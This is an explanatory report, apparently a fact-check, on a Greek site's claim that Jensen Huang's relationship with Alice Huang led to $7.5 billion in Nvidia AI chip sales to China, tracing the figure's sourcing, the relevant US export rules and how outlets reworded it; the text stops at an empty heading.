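# The Greek press claim that Jensen Huang's relationship with Alice Huang led to $7.5 billion in Nvidia AI chip sales to China

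## The people, companies and export rules behind the claim

On 11 November 2026, the Greek technology site Techgear reported that a relationship between Jensen Huang, chief executive of the US chipmaker Nvidia, and the Chinese businesswoman Alice Huang had led to $7.5 billion in AI chip sales to China. The US technology publication The Information had published the figure a day earlier in an exclusive, *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang*.

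The claim concerns Nvidia's A100, H100 and H200, which are AI chips, or GPUs, that companies use to train and run AI models. For years the United States has required a licence to send them to China. The claim could allege a very large breach of US export controls or describe trade that no rule forbade at the time, depending largely on who bought the chips, where they physically went, and in which month.

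### The people and their companies

Jensen Huang co-founded Nvidia and has led it for more than three decades. He owns about 3.6 percent of the company and does not have majority voting control, according to Reuters in *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair* (2026). He and Alice Huang are not related.

Alice Huang, whom some reports call Huang Le, is a Chinese citizen who worked in finance before entering the chip business. The Associated Press, in *Alice Huang, who reportedly had an affair with Nvidia CEO* (2026), traced her career from HSBC's private bank in Hong Kong and the Chinese investment bank CITIC Securities to Shanghai Hexi Investment, where she held senior posts from about 2015 to 2017. *How Shanghai fund manager Kang Wei introduced his wife Alice Huang* (Morales, 2026), an article on Tom's Hardware, names Hexi's founder, Kang Wei, as her husband and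 as the person who introduced her to Jensen Huang. The Associated Press found Kang's name next to hers in some records but did not mention a marriage.

Megaspeed, a cloud computing company in Singapore and a large Nvidia customer, is at the centre of the matter. It rents out the computing power of Nvidia chips in Southeast Asian data centres. The company began in 2015 as 7Road International, the overseas arm of the Chinese video game developer 7Road. Scribner (2026) reported in the Axios article *What we know about the mystery woman* that Hexi had investment connections to 7Road. Alice Huang sold 7Road a cloud business in 2019. In March 2023, 7Road International changed its name to Megaspeed International, all its shares passed to her British Virgin Islands company, Huang Le Limited, and she became managing director.

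Her role after that year is in dispute. By November 2023 she was no longer a director, and the shares had gone to a Singaporean businessman, Tan Yong Pong. Yet a Megaspeed employee told Culper Research that she was "actually still our boss", and employees gave the Wall Street Journal a similar account. Culper is a short seller, an investor that profits when a share price falls, so its account alone would be weak evidence. But Megaspeed says she left in August 2025, about 21 months after she gave up her directorship, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed* (2026). What she did there during those months is unclear. Megaspeed maintains that its business is legitimate and has announced an internal investigation by outside lawyers, according to PBS News' *Megaspeed says Alice Huang left in 2025* (2026).

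Speedmatrix (also spelled SpeedMatrix or Speed Matrix) is Megaspeed's subsidiary in Malaysia, one of the countries where Megaspeed uses data centres to serve Chinese customers. Century Litong is a Shanghai company, founded in June 2023, and press reports tie it to Alice Huang's family. Reuters describes it as linked to Megaspeed and as an Nvidia "preferred cloud partner" from 2023, a status that gave it priority access to chips. Scribner, citing Bloomberg, writes that Megaspeed also became an official Nvidia cloud partner that year. Both accounts may be right. Because Century Litong is in China, every controlled chip sent to it needed a US licence from the company's founding. The licensing rules were less simple for Megaspeed, which is in Singapore.

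Alice Huang, her husband and her sister built a network of such companies across China and Singapore to acquire Nvidia chips, according to The Information's account as relayed by Reuters, which could not verify it. The Information's later article, *Nvidia Introduced Alibaba to Alice Huang for Workaround on U.S. Export Controls*, cites three people with direct knowledge who said Nvidia's sales team introduced the Chinese technology company Alibaba to her months before the export controls of 2022. The Information had dated her relationship with Jensen Huang to "at least 2023". If both dates are right, she was doing business with Nvidia's sales staff before any documented tie to its chief executive, which matters for the claim that the personal relationship led to the sales.

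A separate allegation is that Alice Huang worked for Chinese intelligence. The New York Times reported that a memo told top US policymakers of intelligence that China's Ministry of State Security had recruited her to influence Nvidia to make its most advanced chips more available in China. China's foreign ministry calls the allegation unsubstantiated. Jensen Huang disputes that she is a Chinese asset, as PBS News reported in *3 takeaways from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (December 2026). Nvidia's board says it has no reason to believe she obtained trade secrets. Singapore's government, which confirmed in late October that it was investigating Megaspeed, said it was not investigating her. She has not commented since the news broke, and neither the Associated Press nor Reuters could reach her.

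### Which chips needed a licence, and from when

The Bureau of Industry and Security, part of the US Commerce Department, writes the export rules. Its *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) recounts that it issued its first general controls on advanced AI chips for China on 7 October 2022. Nvidia was restricted some weeks earlier. WorldECR's *New licence requirement may force NVIDIA to ‘transition’ operations out of China* quotes a securities filing in which the company disclosed a government notice of 26 August 2022. From that day, Nvidia needed a licence for any future export of the A100 or the "forthcoming" H100 to China, including Hong Kong. The requirement did not apply to A100s sent to China before then.

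A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Commerce Strengthens Restrictions on Advanced Computing Semiconductors* (2023), released on 17 October, set out tighter rules that took effect on 17 November. They kept the licence requirement for all of China but changed the technical test. The speed of a chip's links to other chips no longer counted. A chip was now controlled if it exceeded either the existing performance threshold or a new one for "performance density", which the bureau added to prevent future workarounds. Applications for China faced a presumption of denial, meaning that refusal was the default.

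Another part of the 2023 package matters more to this claim. It required a licence to send controlled chips anywhere in the world to a company whose headquarters or ultimate parent was in China. The bureau's stated purpose was to stop Chinese firms from getting chips through foreign subsidiaries and branches. Some doubt arose later about whether this requirement still applied after other changes to the rules, and on 31 May 2026 the bureau issued guidance confirming that it did, as the legal note *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026) explains.

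On 8 December 2025 President Donald Trump announced that the United States would allow sales of the H200 to China in exchange for a 25 percent fee to the government, according to JD Supra, a site that publishes law firms' analyses. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) formally changed the rules on 15 January 2026. It kept the licence requirement but replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for the H200, its equivalents and less advanced chips, provided their processing performance is below 21,000 on the bureau's scale and their memory bandwidth is below 6,500 gigabytes a second.

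The conditions require an exporter to certify that the Chinese order will not delay orders for US customers, and they limit shipments of the product to China and Macau to half of what US customers receive. An independent US laboratory must test the chips before export, and the buyer must screen its own customers.

The relaxation applies only to exports from the United States to users in China or Macau. Re-exports to China from a third country, and exports to Chinese-headquartered companies elsewhere, still face a presumption of denial. So even in 2026, the new policy did not cover H200s shipped to China through Singapore or Malaysia.

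### Sale, shipment, remote access and diversion

News outlets describe the same $7.5 billion differently. The Information uses "sales" in its headline and "shipment" in its summary, while Morales's headline uses "smuggling". EconoTimes' *Nvidia chips worth at least $7.5 billion reach China, YTN reports* (2026) relays a South Korean broadcast that relied on Reuters and The Information. According to its headline, the chips reached China, but its text refers to the supply of "chips or access to their computing power" and notes that the account did not establish how much reached China physically. These are four separate events that US law treated differently.

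The Export Control Reform Act of 2018, the statute behind the controls, authorises the government to regulate exports, re-exports and transfers within a country. Whether a sale by Nvidia or a dealer needs a licence therefore depends on where the goods go and who receives them, and an invoice to a Singapore company does not by itself amount to a sale to China. From 17 November 2023, the buyer's headquarters and ultimate parent also counted. Megaspeed passed from Alice Huang's company to its Singaporean owner that same month. The timing is not evidence of motive, but it makes who really controlled Megaspeed a legal question.

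Shipments into China are the clearest case, because the export rules covered them throughout the period at issue, whether the chips came directly from the United States or through another country.

Remote access means renting computing power on chips in a data centre without owning or receiving the chips. A Chinese company can train a model this way on chips in Malaysia, and for most of the period the export rules did not cover this. In October 2023 the bureau only asked for public comment on the risks of such services. In 2025 Michael Lawler, a Republican member of the House of Representatives, told Congress that "physical export controls" did not apply to remote access, according to the Associated Press report *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (ABC News, 2026).

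The January 2026 policy required applicants for H200 licences to list remote users in China and some other countries, but this applied only to chips under those licences. The general restriction came on 16 November 2026, five days after Techgear's article, and took effect immediately. Overseas data centres that serve companies from China and certain other countries must now identify their end users, and chip sales to Malaysia and Singapore, among others, face additional licensing requirements. John Moolenaar, who chairs the House committee on China, welcomed the closing of "loopholes China has been exploiting for years" in the Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026). Moolenaar meant this as a criticism of China, but the word "loopholes" also implies that the earlier rules had not covered what China was doing.

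Diversion means sending controlled goods to a destination or user other than the one on the declaration or licence. Throughout the period of these events, diversion was a violation if the true destination needed a licence that nobody had. Investigators suspect diversion in Megaspeed's case, but Megaspeed denies it.

A hypothetical sale shows how the four can be confused. Suppose Nvidia sells an H100 to Megaspeed in 2024, and Megaspeed is not in fact headquartered in China. The chip goes into a server in Malaysia, and a Chinese AI developer rents time on it. Nvidia has made a sale and a Chinese company has benefited, but no chip has entered China and the rental needed no licence. Now suppose somebody moves the same server to Shenzhen. That shipment is illegal, but Nvidia's revenue is the same in both cases, so a dollar figure for its sales doesn't show whether chips were shipped illegally.

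### The course of the affair

- October 2025: The first press report on Megaspeed raises the question of whether the company helps Chinese customers get round US export controls. Singapore's police investigate it for possible breaches of local law, without naming the offences. Megaspeed later denies any illegal activity.
- 29 October 2026: The New York Times reports that Jensen Huang had a close relationship with Alice Huang and that US officials regard her as a Chinese intelligence asset.
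- 7–8 November 2026: In a letter to Nvidia's employees, Jensen Huang admits the relationship. The letter does not name her, Scribner notes. Trump says on 9 November that Huang told him he had "absolutely no idea" that the woman was a spy.
- 10 November 2026: The Information publishes its report, with the figure of at least $7.5 billion.
- 11 November 2026: Techgear carries the claim in Greek.
- 12 November 2026: Jensen Huang resigns as chief executive.
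- 23 November 2026: Nvidia reinstates him. On the same day, according to *Jensen Huang returns to Nvidia as questions swirl about Megaspeed*, the Commerce Department adds Megaspeed and its affiliates to the Entity List, its list of organisations that may receive controlled US goods only under a licence.
- 3 December 2026: Jensen Huang testifies at a US Senate hearing.

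## The Information's report of 10 November 2026 and the origin of the $7.5 billion figure

The $7.5 billion figure comes from one article, The Information's *How Jensen Huang’s Yearslong Ties to Alice Huang*. The publication wrote in its public summary that the rapport between the two Huangs had "facilitated the shipment of at least $7.5 billion worth" of Nvidia chips. Only subscribers can read the full article, so most of what the public knows about it has come through other outlets.

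The report spread mainly through Reuters. The South Korean broadcaster YTN drew on Reuters, and EconoTimes wrote up YTN's broadcast in English. *젠슨 황 불륜녀, 中에 엔비디아 반도체 10조원 공급 정황* (정, 2026), on the South Korean news site iNews24, summarised Reuters. *앨리스 황, 10조원대 엔비디아 칩 中 밀반입* (조, 2026), in the newspaper Segye Ilbo, cited The Information directly. All of these outlets repeated The Information's report, so their agreement on the sum does not confirm it. EconoTimes' version was also translated from English into Korean and back, which seems to have blurred an important detail.

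### The alleged supply network

The alleged mechanism starts with Century Litong, a Shanghai company founded in June 2023. By October it was an Nvidia preferred cloud partner, which gave it priority access to chips. EconoTimes and 정 both report this, but neither explains who at Nvidia approved the status, what Century Litong had to show for it, or how long other companies had to wait. Gaining the status within about four months of being founded may have been a favour or the normal pace for a cloud company with money to spend.

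Partner status did not replace an export licence, so Nvidia could lawfully give the company priority only for less powerful chips or for controlled chips that had a licence.

Export controls then held up orders. According to EconoTimes, Alice Huang used her connections "with Nvidia and others" to secure supplies. The claim that the relationship led to the sales depends most on this step, which is also the least detailed. Neither EconoTimes nor 정 dates the delays, identifies an order or names a contact. The "others" could include suppliers such as dealers or server makers.

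It is also unclear what securing supplies involved. The description would fit a stalled order that went ahead lawfully, because the government granted a licence or the chips went to a permitted buyer with a data centre outside China. It would also fit diversion, in which somebody conceals the chips' true destination.

The network reportedly supplied about 240,000 chips. Tom's Hardware's *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* reported that most were H100s and H200s, and 정 also lists the A100. According to EconoTimes, Chinese companies either got the chips themselves or rented time on them in data centres. The customers, among them Alibaba, Tencent and some smaller AI firms, trained models with the computing power and used it for other tasks. The account that EconoTimes relayed did not break the total down by company or separate direct deliveries to China, which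 needed a licence, from rentals abroad, which generally did not.

Speedmatrix won Alibaba as a major customer through an arrangement that used servers and intellectual property as collateral, though EconoTimes does not explain who pledged them to whom. Because Speedmatrix is in Malaysia, its business with Alibaba looks more like remote access than import into China. This inference is based on the company's location and would not hold if Speedmatrix's servers later moved.

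The US Commerce Department had already detected a large order for AI chips, and one of its representatives visited a Megaspeed data centre. According to EconoTimes, the official found "unpacked" Nvidia equipment stacked up, but 정's Korean article says more clearly that the equipment was still in its packaging. Boxed servers can't supply computing power, and these may have been waiting for installation or for shipment elsewhere. Neither outlet reports which the official suspected.

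According to the story, Taiwan's authorities monitored Alice Huang's visits at Washington's request, and Singapore's authorities summoned her over allegations that included false import declarations. Singapore closed the case for insufficient evidence, and she then left for Shanghai. A closed case would be consistent with the Singapore government's later statement that it was not investigating her. It does little to settle whether US law was broken, because a false import declaration in Singapore is a different offence from an unlicensed re-export to China.

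Megaspeed kept pursuing related projects. An executive linked to Alice Huang directed the construction of a data centre in Malaysia, and another connected company sent engineers. If that is right, her associates were still involved in the business after she left, which is relevant to the dispute over who controlled it.

### What the sum and the chip count rest on

It is unclear how The Information arrived at $7.5 billion. Its public summary cites no document or person for the figure, and neither EconoTimes nor 정 gives a basis for it. One account of the report cites two people who know Alice Huang, but as sources for how she built the network, not for the figure. The Information cited three people with direct knowledge in the summaries of two later articles, its report that Nvidia's sales team introduced Alibaba to her and *Alice Huang’s Companies Invested in DeepSeek, Promising Nvidia Chips*.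 The difference may mean little, since the 10 November summary breaks off in mid-sentence and the attribution may come after the break.

The basis matters because different kinds of evidence would support different claims:

- Invoices or company accounts would show what the network paid, but the total might include whole servers and dealers' margins as well as Nvidia's chips.
- Customs records would show physical shipments and their declared destinations. A chip delivered to a Malaysian data centre would appear as an import into Malaysia, and a smuggled chip might not appear at all.
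- People inside the companies might know the total, or only the part that they handled.
- The sum could be a chip count multiplied by a price. Dividing $7.5 billion by 240,000 gives about $31,000 a chip. If The Information did the calculation this way, the dollar figure adds no evidence to the count, and an error in the count would carry straight through to the sum.

The words "at least" suggest that The Information meant $7.5 billion as a minimum, perhaps because it left out deals it could not confirm or assumed a conservative price. A cautious estimate of the amount does not make it more certain where the chips went.

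Reuters' *Alice Huang-linked firms listed $270 mil. in AI servers in China* (2026) has since drawn on Chinese central-bank records of financing secured against servers, but the records do not establish that the servers held banned chips.

Even if the $7.5 billion sum is accurate, it could be a poor measure of sales to China. If the 240,000 chips include those that Chinese companies rented, the sum includes the full value of hardware that stayed abroad and that its users never bought. The rent would be a different amount, and customers from other countries may have used the same chips at other times. The $7.5 billion would then be the value of the equipment that the network used to serve Chinese companies, whereas The Information's headline describes it as the value of chips sold to China.

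### The change from "supplied" to "imported"

Within days a stronger version was circulating. It quoted The Information as reporting that the Litong group (Century Litong and its related firms) had imported 240,000 chips "into China". This drew the objection that the publication's first version had been different.

The objection has some force. In the first version, as 정 relayed it, the 240,000 chips had either entered China or served Chinese customers from data centres overseas. If the Litong group imported all of them into China, none could have been rented out from abroad, and every one would have needed a US licence. The Malaysian data centres would then have been a separate business or a stop on the way to China.

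But the first version may itself have been ambiguous. The headline already included the words "Sales to China", and on the same day Tom's Hardware wrote that Alice Huang had helped to move 240,000 "banned" chips into China. 조 reported that chips worth at least $7.5 billion had gone into China, but said only that the network had secured the 240,000 chips. Journalists who worked from the same article, or from close summaries of it, reached different conclusions about where the chips were.

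The "into China" quotation most likely comes from an article about the Chinese AI company DeepSeek that The Information published around 12 November. The article's public summary covers only the investments that Alice Huang's companies made in DeepSeek, so the quotation's origin remains unconfirmed, and it is unclear whether The Information had learned more about the chips' destination or had only shortened its earlier description.

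The Information's public wording became stronger over time. On 10 November it wrote of a "shipment", but the summary of its later article on Alibaba described Alice Huang as "involved in smuggling Nvidia chips into China". Smuggling implies an illegal movement of goods, and renting out chips in Malaysia is not one. In his write-up of the original report, 정 added that nobody had confirmed a breach of US export controls.

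### What Jensen Huang is reported to have done

The Information wrote in its headline that the ties "enabled" the sales, which suggests that the sales could not have happened without them. Its summary used a weaker verb, "facilitated", which means only that the rapport made the shipment easier. Neither verb specifies anything that Jensen Huang did.

EconoTimes and 정 report that Jensen Huang met Alice Huang over three years in places including Shanghai, Taiwan and Nvidia's Silicon Valley headquarters, but they report little else about his conduct. Neither outlet reports that he approved an order, moved her companies up the queue, told his staff to help her or knew where the chips would end up. 정 also wrote that there was no confirmation that Jensen Huang was involved in anything illegal.

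The reports describe much more conduct by Alice Huang than by Jensen Huang. At a technology event in Taiwan in June 2024, she said that she could summon him, and according to 정 she used the friendship to win the trust of investors and people in the industry. The Financial Times had published a similar finding on 9 November, the day before The Information's article. According to 조 (2026), in *앨리스 황, 中 투자자들에 엔비디아 GPU 확보 장담” [젠슨 황 스캔들 파장]*, the Financial Times reported that she and Kang Wei tried in early 2025 to raise hundreds of millions of dollars for data centres in Southeast Asia, and that she assured investors that getting GPUs was not a problem.

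The relationship could have helped Alice Huang's business without any action by Jensen Huang. Investors and customers may have trusted her because they had seen the two together. Nvidia's sales staff may have looked after a customer they knew was close to the chief executive, without being told to. In either case The Information could fairly write that the rapport "facilitated" the shipments. Intervening in the allocation of scarce chips would be much more serious, but showing that he did so would take other evidence, such as his messages to staff or records of who released the stalled orders. EconoTimes and 정 mention no such evidence.

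The Information's *Jensen Huang’s Right-Hand Man Oversaw Chip Customers* later reported that major customers who wanted chips or attention could turn to Jay Puri, Nvidia's longtime sales chief, and that Alice Huang was one of them. This makes it harder to assume that her supplies depended on Jensen Huang, but Puri was close to him, so it does not rule out his influence.

### Replies to the report

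Neither EconoTimes nor 정 included a reply from Nvidia, Alice Huang, Century Litong, Alibaba or Tencent. Nvidia's board was already facing questions when the article came out, and had begun an independent investigation by 9 November. 조 reported that the board had assigned the inquiry to Joon Kim, a former acting US attorney.

Since then, Nvidia and its chief executive have made statements only in response to later events. On 1 December, before closed testimony to two committees of the House of Representatives, Jensen Huang released a written statement saying that he had not thought Alice Huang was a spy. He also stressed compliance with export controls, but only as far as he knew, according to 송 (2026) in *젠슨 황, 의회 증언서 스파이 의혹 부인하면서도 ‘제가 아는 한’ 단서 달았다*. In response to a New York Times investigation, Nvidia likewise maintained that it had followed the rules and promised stronger tracking of its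 chips (The Straits Times, *Restricted Nvidia chips found at firms in China linked to Alice Huang*, 2026).

These statements and much of The Information's account could both be true, because someone else may have sent lawfully sold chips on to China without Nvidia's knowledge.

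## What Techgear wrote on 11 November and how it credited the figure

Techgear published Christos Elpidis's article a day after The Information's report and updated it the same afternoon. Its headline is close to The Information's, in which the ties between the two Huangs "Enabled" chip "Sales to China". The page also has a bulleted summary and a description, the text that search engines and social networks usually show with a link.

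Techgear wrote in the article's description that the scandal "led to" the sale of the chips. In the opening paragraph, Elpidis wrote more cautiously that the relationship φέρεται (roughly, "is said to") have eased the sale. Greek reporters use the word much as English-speaking ones use "allegedly". The bulleted summary has no such word and presents the sale as fact.

Even the careful version, in which the relationship "allegedly eased" a sale, casts doubt only on the relationship's effect and treats the sale as fact. Yet on 11 November it was just as uncertain how many of the chips had gone to China and how many were in other countries, where Chinese companies rented them.

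The description also gets the order of events wrong. The scandal broke on 29 October 2026, but the alleged supplies date from 2023 onwards, so the scandal cannot have led to them. Techgear presumably meant that the relationship did. People who don't click the link will see only this description.

### How the claims compare with The Information's

Techgear gave the same two main figures as The Information, $7.5 billion and 240,000 chips, but moved "at least" from the dollars to the chips. A Greek reader would therefore take $7.5 billion for the total, when the original report gave it as a minimum. Reuters, in *Nvidia faces deepening scrutiny over China chip ties, CEO affair*, kept "at least" before the dollars and gave the number of chips as "about 240,000".

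The change also affects how the implied average price of about $31,000 a chip compares with market prices. That price is roughly a minimum if the sum is a minimum and the count is about right, but a maximum if the count is the minimum and the sum is exact. The slip has no bearing on whether the chips reached China, though it may be a sign that Elpidis worked from a summary or translation.

Techgear described the chips as sold to China, without separating shipments from remote access. Other outlets did much the same, including Reuters, which cited The Information as reporting that Alice Huang helped to move about 240,000 chips "into China". A copy of the Reuters report was online early on 11 November, so the phrase was already circulating before The Information's article on DeepSeek came out around 12 November. EconoTimes was more careful and noted that the amount physically reaching China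 was not established. Its caveat went online shortly after midnight UTC on 11 November, many hours before Techgear's afternoon update.

Techgear also wrote that the exports had prompted the FBI to act, but the news agencies gave a different reason. In the Associated Press report *Trump says FBI is looking at Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's affair*, Boak, Kim and Huamani (2026) quoted Trump as saying on 9 November that the FBI was looking into the matter "in terms of something else", and they called it a counterintelligence investigation. Reuters likewise wrote that the FBI was examining whether a foreign intelligence operation had targeted Jensen Huang.

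The export inquiry had a separate history. *How Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's extramarital affair could cause collateral damage* (Boak, Bedayn and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Commerce Department had passed its investigation of Megaspeed to the Justice Department, whose National Security Division was looking into possible export violations. The FBI is part of the Justice Department and may have been helping, so Techgear's sentence is not necessarily wrong. But it combines two inquiries that the agencies described separately, and it can suggest that the FBI acted because of the $7.5 billion in sales, although Trump had spoken about the FBI the day before that figure was published.

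### The credit for the figure

The $7.5 billion figure originated with The Information, but Techgear does not name that publication beside it. Techgear instead links to an Associated Press story of 10 November, which the agency's own article of 11 November, by Boak, Bedayn and colleagues, also links to. It is unconfirmed whether the 10 November story contains the figure. If it does, Techgear credited an intermediary that was repeating The Information's report, and if it does not, the link does not support the sum.

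Elpidis does seem to have used Associated Press material for another figure. On 9 November, Yamat (2026), in *Nvidia investigates whether CEO Jensen Huang was targeted by Chinese spy*, put Megaspeed's purchases from Nvidia over two years at more than $4.8 billion, and Techgear has a matching line. Yamat credited the New York Times for that figure. Yamat's article cannot have been the source of the $7.5 billion, because it appeared a day before The Information's report. Techgear's article therefore combines figures that came from two separate newspaper investigations and not from the Associated Press, one for a single company's purchases and the other for a whole network's chips.

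Techgear may have had an innocent reason for not naming The Information. Reuters introduced the $7.5 billion figure near the top of its report with the words "allegations emerged" and did not say there who had made them. It named The Information much further down, in a passage on Alice Huang that gave the number of chips. Anyone who translated only the opening would have seen the figure but no publication to credit. A free agency story may also have been a more useful link for Greek readers than The Information's paywalled one.

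Still, the credit was easy to find. Erard (2026) had named The Information and linked to it on the afternoon of 10 November in *La amante de Jensen Huang habría ayudado a desviar 7.500 millones*, on the Spanish technology site Hipertextual. EconoTimes and Outlook India's *Jensen Huang's Relationship Linked To $7.5 Billion Nvidia Chip Shipments To China* (2026) had also named it by the morning of 11 November, Athens time.

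The omission matters because the figure had only one source. Reuters said that it could not independently verify the reports and that Alibaba, Tencent, Megaspeed and Century Litong were not immediately available for comment. Readers can allow for a single source if they know about it, but a link to the Associated Press may lead them to assume that a large news agency had confirmed the figure.

### Other retellings of 10 to 13 November

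Tom's Hardware published two articles with the figure, *Alice Huang reportedly instrumental in securing over $7.5 billion* and a later one by Morales. The table's wording comes from both headlines.

| Outlet | Date (November 2026) | Wording | Qualifier on the sum | Source named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Information | 10 | "facilitated the shipment of"; "Enabled" in the headline | "at least"; "$7 Billion-Plus" in the headline | Original report |
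| Hipertextual (Erard) | 10 | "habría ayudado a desviar" (is said to have helped divert) | None in the headline; "about" and "at least" in the text | The Information, with a link |
| YTN, relayed by EconoTimes | 10 (broadcast), 11 (article) | "reached Chinese companies" | "at least" | Reuters and The Information |
| Reuters | 11 (republished copy) | "aided" | "at least" | The Information, further down |
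| Outlook India | 11 | "Linked To"; "helped facilitate" in the summary | None | The Information |
| Techgear | 11 | "led to"; "allegedly" eased | None; "at least" moved to the chips | Not beside the sum; links to the Associated Press |
| Tom's Hardware | Between 10 and 13 | "reportedly instrumental in securing" | "over" | None in the headline |
| Tom's Hardware (Morales) | 13 | "built a $7.5 billion Nvidia AI GPU smuggling operation" | None | None in the headline |

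Erard wrote of diversion on the first day and Outlook India used one of the mildest verbs a day later, so the wording did not grow steadily stronger.

### From "facilitated" to "led to"

"Linked to" is the weakest of these claims, because it could be true if the relationship and the shipments merely involved some of the same people. Outlook India returned to The Information's verb, "facilitate", in its summary and said the shipments went to "Chinese companies". That is safer than "China" in its headline, since a Chinese company can use chips in Malaysia.

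"Led to" is a stronger causal claim than "aided" or "facilitated". Suppose that without her connection to Jensen Huang, Alice Huang's companies would have obtained all the same chips three months later. The relationship would then have aided the shipments, but not led to them. "Led to" is right only if the sales would not have happened, or would have been much smaller, without the relationship. One way to test that would be to compare her companies' orders with those of similar buyers who had no such connection. None of these retellings describes such a comparison.

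Techgear's description is close to "Enabled" in The Information's headline and stronger than the verb in The Information's summary, so Elpidis did not invent the causal claim.

On 9 November Mollman (2026) wrote in *NVIDIA's Jensen Huang and China*, a Newsweek timeline, that the order of events did not by itself establish that Alice Huang had influenced Jensen Huang's positions on China or on US export policy. The same is true of chip orders, because although reports trace both Century Litong's partner status and the relationship to 2023, the dates alone cannot show that one caused the other.

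Many retellings also replaced The Information's word for the relationship. Its summary credited a "rapport", which could mean friendship or a good business relationship. Techgear's description wrote of a "scandal", and Erard called Alice Huang Jensen Huang's lover. Mollman noted that Jensen Huang had not publicly identified her as the woman in question. The identification rested on the New York Times' account of what he had told Nvidia's board. If the two did business on friendly terms and the affair had no effect on chip supplies, The Information's claim about a rapport could still be true, but it would be false to say that the affair led to the sales.

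### Diversion and smuggling

"Divert" and "smuggling" add an accusation that the chips moved illegally. Erard softened it with the Spanish conditional, which newspapers use for unconfirmed reports. Erard wrote "habría ayudado" ("is said to have helped") and used the same form for most of the article's allegations, including that Alice Huang used her closeness to Jensen Huang to get round the US restrictions.

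EconoTimes wrote that Alice Huang used connections with Nvidia "and others" to secure supplies. Erard's Spanish account identifies the others as Nvidia's distributors. This weakens "led to" a little, because a distributor with stock to sell could have supplied her without any decision by Nvidia's chief executive. It is also consistent with distributors treating her well because they knew of her connection to him.

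Morales's headline is the strongest. It omits "reportedly", which Tom's Hardware had used in the headline of its earlier article, and uses "smuggling operation" instead of "securing". A $7.5 billion smuggling operation means that people deliberately organised the illegal movement of chips worth the full sum across a border. If some of the 240,000 chips stayed in data centres abroad, the smuggled ones would be worth less than that, perhaps much less.

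The accounts also differ on who was responsible. In the earlier article's headline, Alice Huang was instrumental in securing the chips, and the three-year relationship was only the period when she did so. In Morales's headline, Alice Huang's husband, Kang Wei, built the operation. Techgear and Reuters, following The Information, presented the relationship itself as the cause, which implicates Jensen Huang.

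The retellers could have taken the word "smuggling" from The Information, whose article of 10 November has "chip smuggling" among its topic labels. Labels are a poor guide to what an article alleges, but The Information later used "smuggling" in the summary of its report on Alibaba. The Segye Ilbo article that cited The Information directly has the Korean word for smuggling in its headline.

Techgear's main claim described a sale, not smuggling. It made a stronger claim about cause than most of the other coverage did, but not about illegality. The two accusations need separate evidence. Jensen Huang's friendship with Alice Huang could have led to lawful sales, and smugglers could have moved chips bought from distributors without any help from him. Proof of smuggling would therefore not be enough to show that the friendship led to the sales, as Techgear claimed.

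## How $7.5 billion compares with the other sums reported, October 2025 to December 2026

Techgear reported $7.5 billion in chips sold to China and about $4.8 billion in purchases by Megaspeed. Between October 2025 and December 2026, other outlets published totals ranging from about $2 billion to $13.3 billion. The totals count different things, and several probably count the same chips, though in date order they look rather like one estimate that grew as reporters learned more.

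### Megaspeed's purchases and imports

In October 2025, The New York Times' *A Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* reported the first total, nearly $2 billion worth of Nvidia's most advanced products bought by Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, Speedmatrix. The article relied on Malaysian import records from the trade data platform ImportGenius, according to ABS News Service's reproduction of the article, *Mystery C.E.O. and Billions in Sales* (2025). Large shipments began a few weeks after the June 2024 event in Taiwan where Alice Huang said she could summon Jensen Huang. Megaspeed bought about $1 billion of Nvidia technology in three months and roughly another billion in the next nine, so the total covers about a year from mid-2024.

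Most of these chips came from Aivres Systems, a Californian server maker with ownership ties to Inspur, a Chinese company that the United States put on the Entity List in 2023. The $2 billion is therefore mostly the value of equipment that Aivres sold, and Nvidia's revenue from it was presumably lower.

US officials were examining whether Megaspeed had diverted "some" of the $2 billion worth of chips to China, according to ABS News Service's copy, so that sum isn't a total for smuggled chips either. But a Tom's Hardware headline, *Singapore company allegedly helped China smuggle $2 billion worth of Nvidia AI*, applied the allegation to the whole sum. In November 2026 Tom's Hardware wrote that Megaspeed had faced accusations of smuggling $2 billion worth of chips. The $7.5 billion figure changed in much the same way a year after the $2 billion did.

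In December 2025 Bloomberg published a larger total, reporting that Megaspeed had imported at least $4.6 billion of Nvidia hardware, including 136,000 GPUs, between its launch in 2023 and November 2025. The fullest retelling is BitcoinEthereumNews' *Megaspeed’s Nvidia imports far exceed usage data, stoking China diversion concerns*, which attributes the count to Malaysian and Indonesian customs records from a firm called Big Trade Data. That site is a cryptocurrency outlet, but DIGITIMES's *US probes top SEA Nvidia buyer over chip smuggling* and Liang (2026), in *Swiftdata, owner of Nvidia-linked Megaspeed, lists address occupied by interior design firm*, also give $4.6 billion and credit Bloomberg.

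The $2.6 billion difference between the New York Times and Bloomberg figures probably has more to do with the records each used than with the period each covered. The New York Times traced shipments to one Malaysian subsidiary of Megaspeed, while Bloomberg also had Indonesian records. Megaspeed made most of its purchases in the six weeks before 15 May 2025, when a US permit system for Southeast Asia was due to start (Trump later scrapped it), and those weeks fall within the year that the New York Times examined.

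More than half of the 136,000 were Blackwells, the generation of Nvidia chips after the H100 and H200, but Nvidia's staff saw only a few thousand Blackwells when they visited Megaspeed's data centres. An Nvidia official told Bloomberg that the company had also inspected warehouses and that the hardware had not gone to China. The official would not say whether the stored chips made up the difference. Either way, the number of chips customers could rent at that point may have been far below the number imported.

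The $4.8 billion figure, which the Associated Press credited to the New York Times, is harder to trace. EconoTimes' *Nvidia Placed Megaspeed on No-Sales List After Records Request* (2026) combines it with Bloomberg's total to give a range of $4.6 billion to $4.8 billion "since 2023" for more than 136,000 chips, and names no source for either figure.

Techgear's "last two years" and Bloomberg's "since 2023" probably cover nearly the same purchases, because Speedmatrix did not exist before 2024 and Megaspeed had too little money in 2023 to buy many chips. The Washington research group C4ADS (2026) dates the $4.6 billion from 2022 to 2025. It credits Bloomberg and the New York Times, so the earlier starting year looks like a mistake rather than a separate finding.

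### Megaspeed's balance sheet

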